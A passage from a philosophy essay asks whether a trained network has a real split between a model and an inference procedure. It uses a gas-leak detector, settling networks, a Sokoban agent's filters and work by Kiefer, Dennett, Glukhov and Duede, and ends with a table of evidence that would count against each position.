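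The detector's weight of 2.77 is a similar case. It measures how strongly a firing sensor indicates a leak, so it looks like a stored association. Adding it to the total is also the step that Bayes' rule requires.

Kiefer distinguishes between kinds of process and, following Gilbert Harman, treats inference as a change in view that makes a set of beliefs more coherent. A network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983 works this way. Each unit stands for a hypothesis and switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the units connected to it. Some units receive evidence from outside, and the rest keep switching until the network settles into a stable pattern of activity.

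We can build the gas-leak detector like this, with one unit for the leak and one for each sensor. The leak unit has the constant $w_0 = -13.86$, and a connection of strength 2.77 runs both ways between it and each sensor unit. Each sensor unit also needs a constant of its own,

$$b_j = \log\frac{q_j}{1-q_j},$$

which is −1.39 in setting A and −0.58 in setting B. That makes 21 numbers. When all ten readings are available, the sensor constants have no effect, and A and B give the same answers as before. When nine sensors are missing, their units switch freely. If the tenth is silent, the leak unit will be on 20% of the time in setting A and 94.5% of the time in setting B, exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

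This detector has about as clear a split as a device can have. The 21 numbers describe the building, and a single switching rule works for every building and every set of missing sensors. An engineer can change the numbers without changing the rule, and can also give the units less time to settle without changing the numbers.

The Helmholtz machine, which Hinton and colleagues described in 1995, has one set of weights for generating data and another for recognising its causes in a single pass. Kiefer says that this pass arguably isn't inference in Harman's sense, and suggests that simple feedforward systems may not infer. The 11-number detector would then infer nothing, although it gives the same answers as the settling detector whenever all ten readings are available. One can define inference that way, but we still wouldn't know from the definition what the 11 numbers are.

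Kiefer also considers the worry that almost any set of connected variables could count as making inferences, and replies that this depends on which variables represent anything. But the paper says little about what gives those variables their content. So we have to decide what counts as part of the model before we can use this account of inference to locate the procedure.

### When the right split depends on the question

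Perhaps the right split depends on the question. An engineer who wants a cheaper gas detector can describe it with 11 numbers, while one who needs to know what happens when a sensor fails has to use 21.

The split can depend on our purpose without being arbitrary. Dennett points out that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas. A driver in Maine needs a road map, but that doesn't make the chart a matter of taste. We stipulate the purpose, but facts determine which split serves it. For example, someone who uses setting B for a building that matches setting A will get wrong answers once a sensor fails.

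The Sokoban agent's filters are a harder case, because the same weights encode what a push does and extend the agent's paths. We should treat the filters as part of the model if we want the agent to play the variant with sliding boxes, and as part of the procedure if we want it to extend its plans only forwards. An edit for one purpose may interfere with the other, and that interference is a fact about the network, whatever we call the filters.

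Glukhov (2026) argues in *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property* that calling two trained systems the same also involves a choice. Testing can show that they differ but can't show that they agree on every input. Comparing weights doesn't settle it either, because reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing any answer. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. A compressed copy may count as the same system for a user who tolerates small differences in its answers, but as a different one for an auditor who compares weights.

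Reordering the units doesn't affect our question, since a split can be real whatever order we list them in. The choice Glukhov describes matters more for the test in which we change the model and keep the procedure. If we change the model by retraining, every weight may move slightly, and we have to decide how far the weights can move before the procedure no longer counts as the same. Glukhov recommends stating the standard in advance, and we agree, because an analyst who sets it afterwards can make almost any split pass.

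### Splits that come in degrees

The answer may differ from one network to another. The settling detector has a real split, but the table has no meaningful one, because each entry combines facts about the building with the result of applying Bayes' rule to them. Many trained networks probably fall in between.

Duede also treats representation as a matter of degree. In a fine-grained model, most parts stand for particular features of the target, as the variables in a simple regression do. A highly idealised model still represents something as a whole, but most of its parts don't stand for particular features. Duede argues that the available evidence gives no general reason to read a trained network's units and weights as fine-grained. Later work has found interpretable parts in particular networks, such as the Sokoban agent's filters, but it doesn't show that networks generally have them.

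A network could also have a clear split for some facts and not for others. It might store a city's location in one place, so that a single edit corrects every answer about how to get there, while its knowledge of grammar is spread through all the weights that produce sentences. Asking whether the whole network has a model would then be less useful than asking which facts we can change separately.

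We could measure how clear the split is by editing a fact, then counting how many of the answers that depend on it change correctly and how many unrelated answers also change. Suppose edits to one network correct 90% of the dependent answers but spoil 20% of the unrelated ones, while edits to another correct 70% and spoil 1%. Which network has the clearer split depends on how much weight we give the spoiled answers, so the ranking is partly a convention. But some comparisons don't depend on the weights, because the settling detector does at least as well as the table on both measures.

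### What would count against each position

The positions are easier to compare if we ask what each would accept as evidence against it.

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The split is only notation | Edits whose effects one decomposition predicts in advance and its manageable rivals don't |
| Internal causes settle the split | Full knowledge of the causes, including the effects of every edit, that still leaves two boundaries equally good |
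| Several patterns can be equally real | An exact process inside the network, with a separate source of error that accounts for its mistakes |
| Training history settles the split | A part that reliably does one job although nothing in training explains why it does |
| The right split depends on the question | A single split that works best for every purpose |
| The split comes in degrees | Networks that nearly all turn out to be clearly divided or not divided at all |

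The conventionalist could still say that predicting an edit's effects only describes a larger function that takes the edit as an input. We can always build another stored-answer decomposition for that function. But for the settling detector, the decomposition would again require a table too large to exist, while the original description needs no additions, so rejecting the table isn't arbitrary.

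The realist has a similar problem with the detector whose first weight is stuck at zero, because we can say either that the procedure ignores a good sensor or that the model describes a useless one. Another experiment on the box wouldn't help, because the box would behave the same way under either description. The descriptions differ on whether the sensor works, and an engineer would have to test the sensor to find out.
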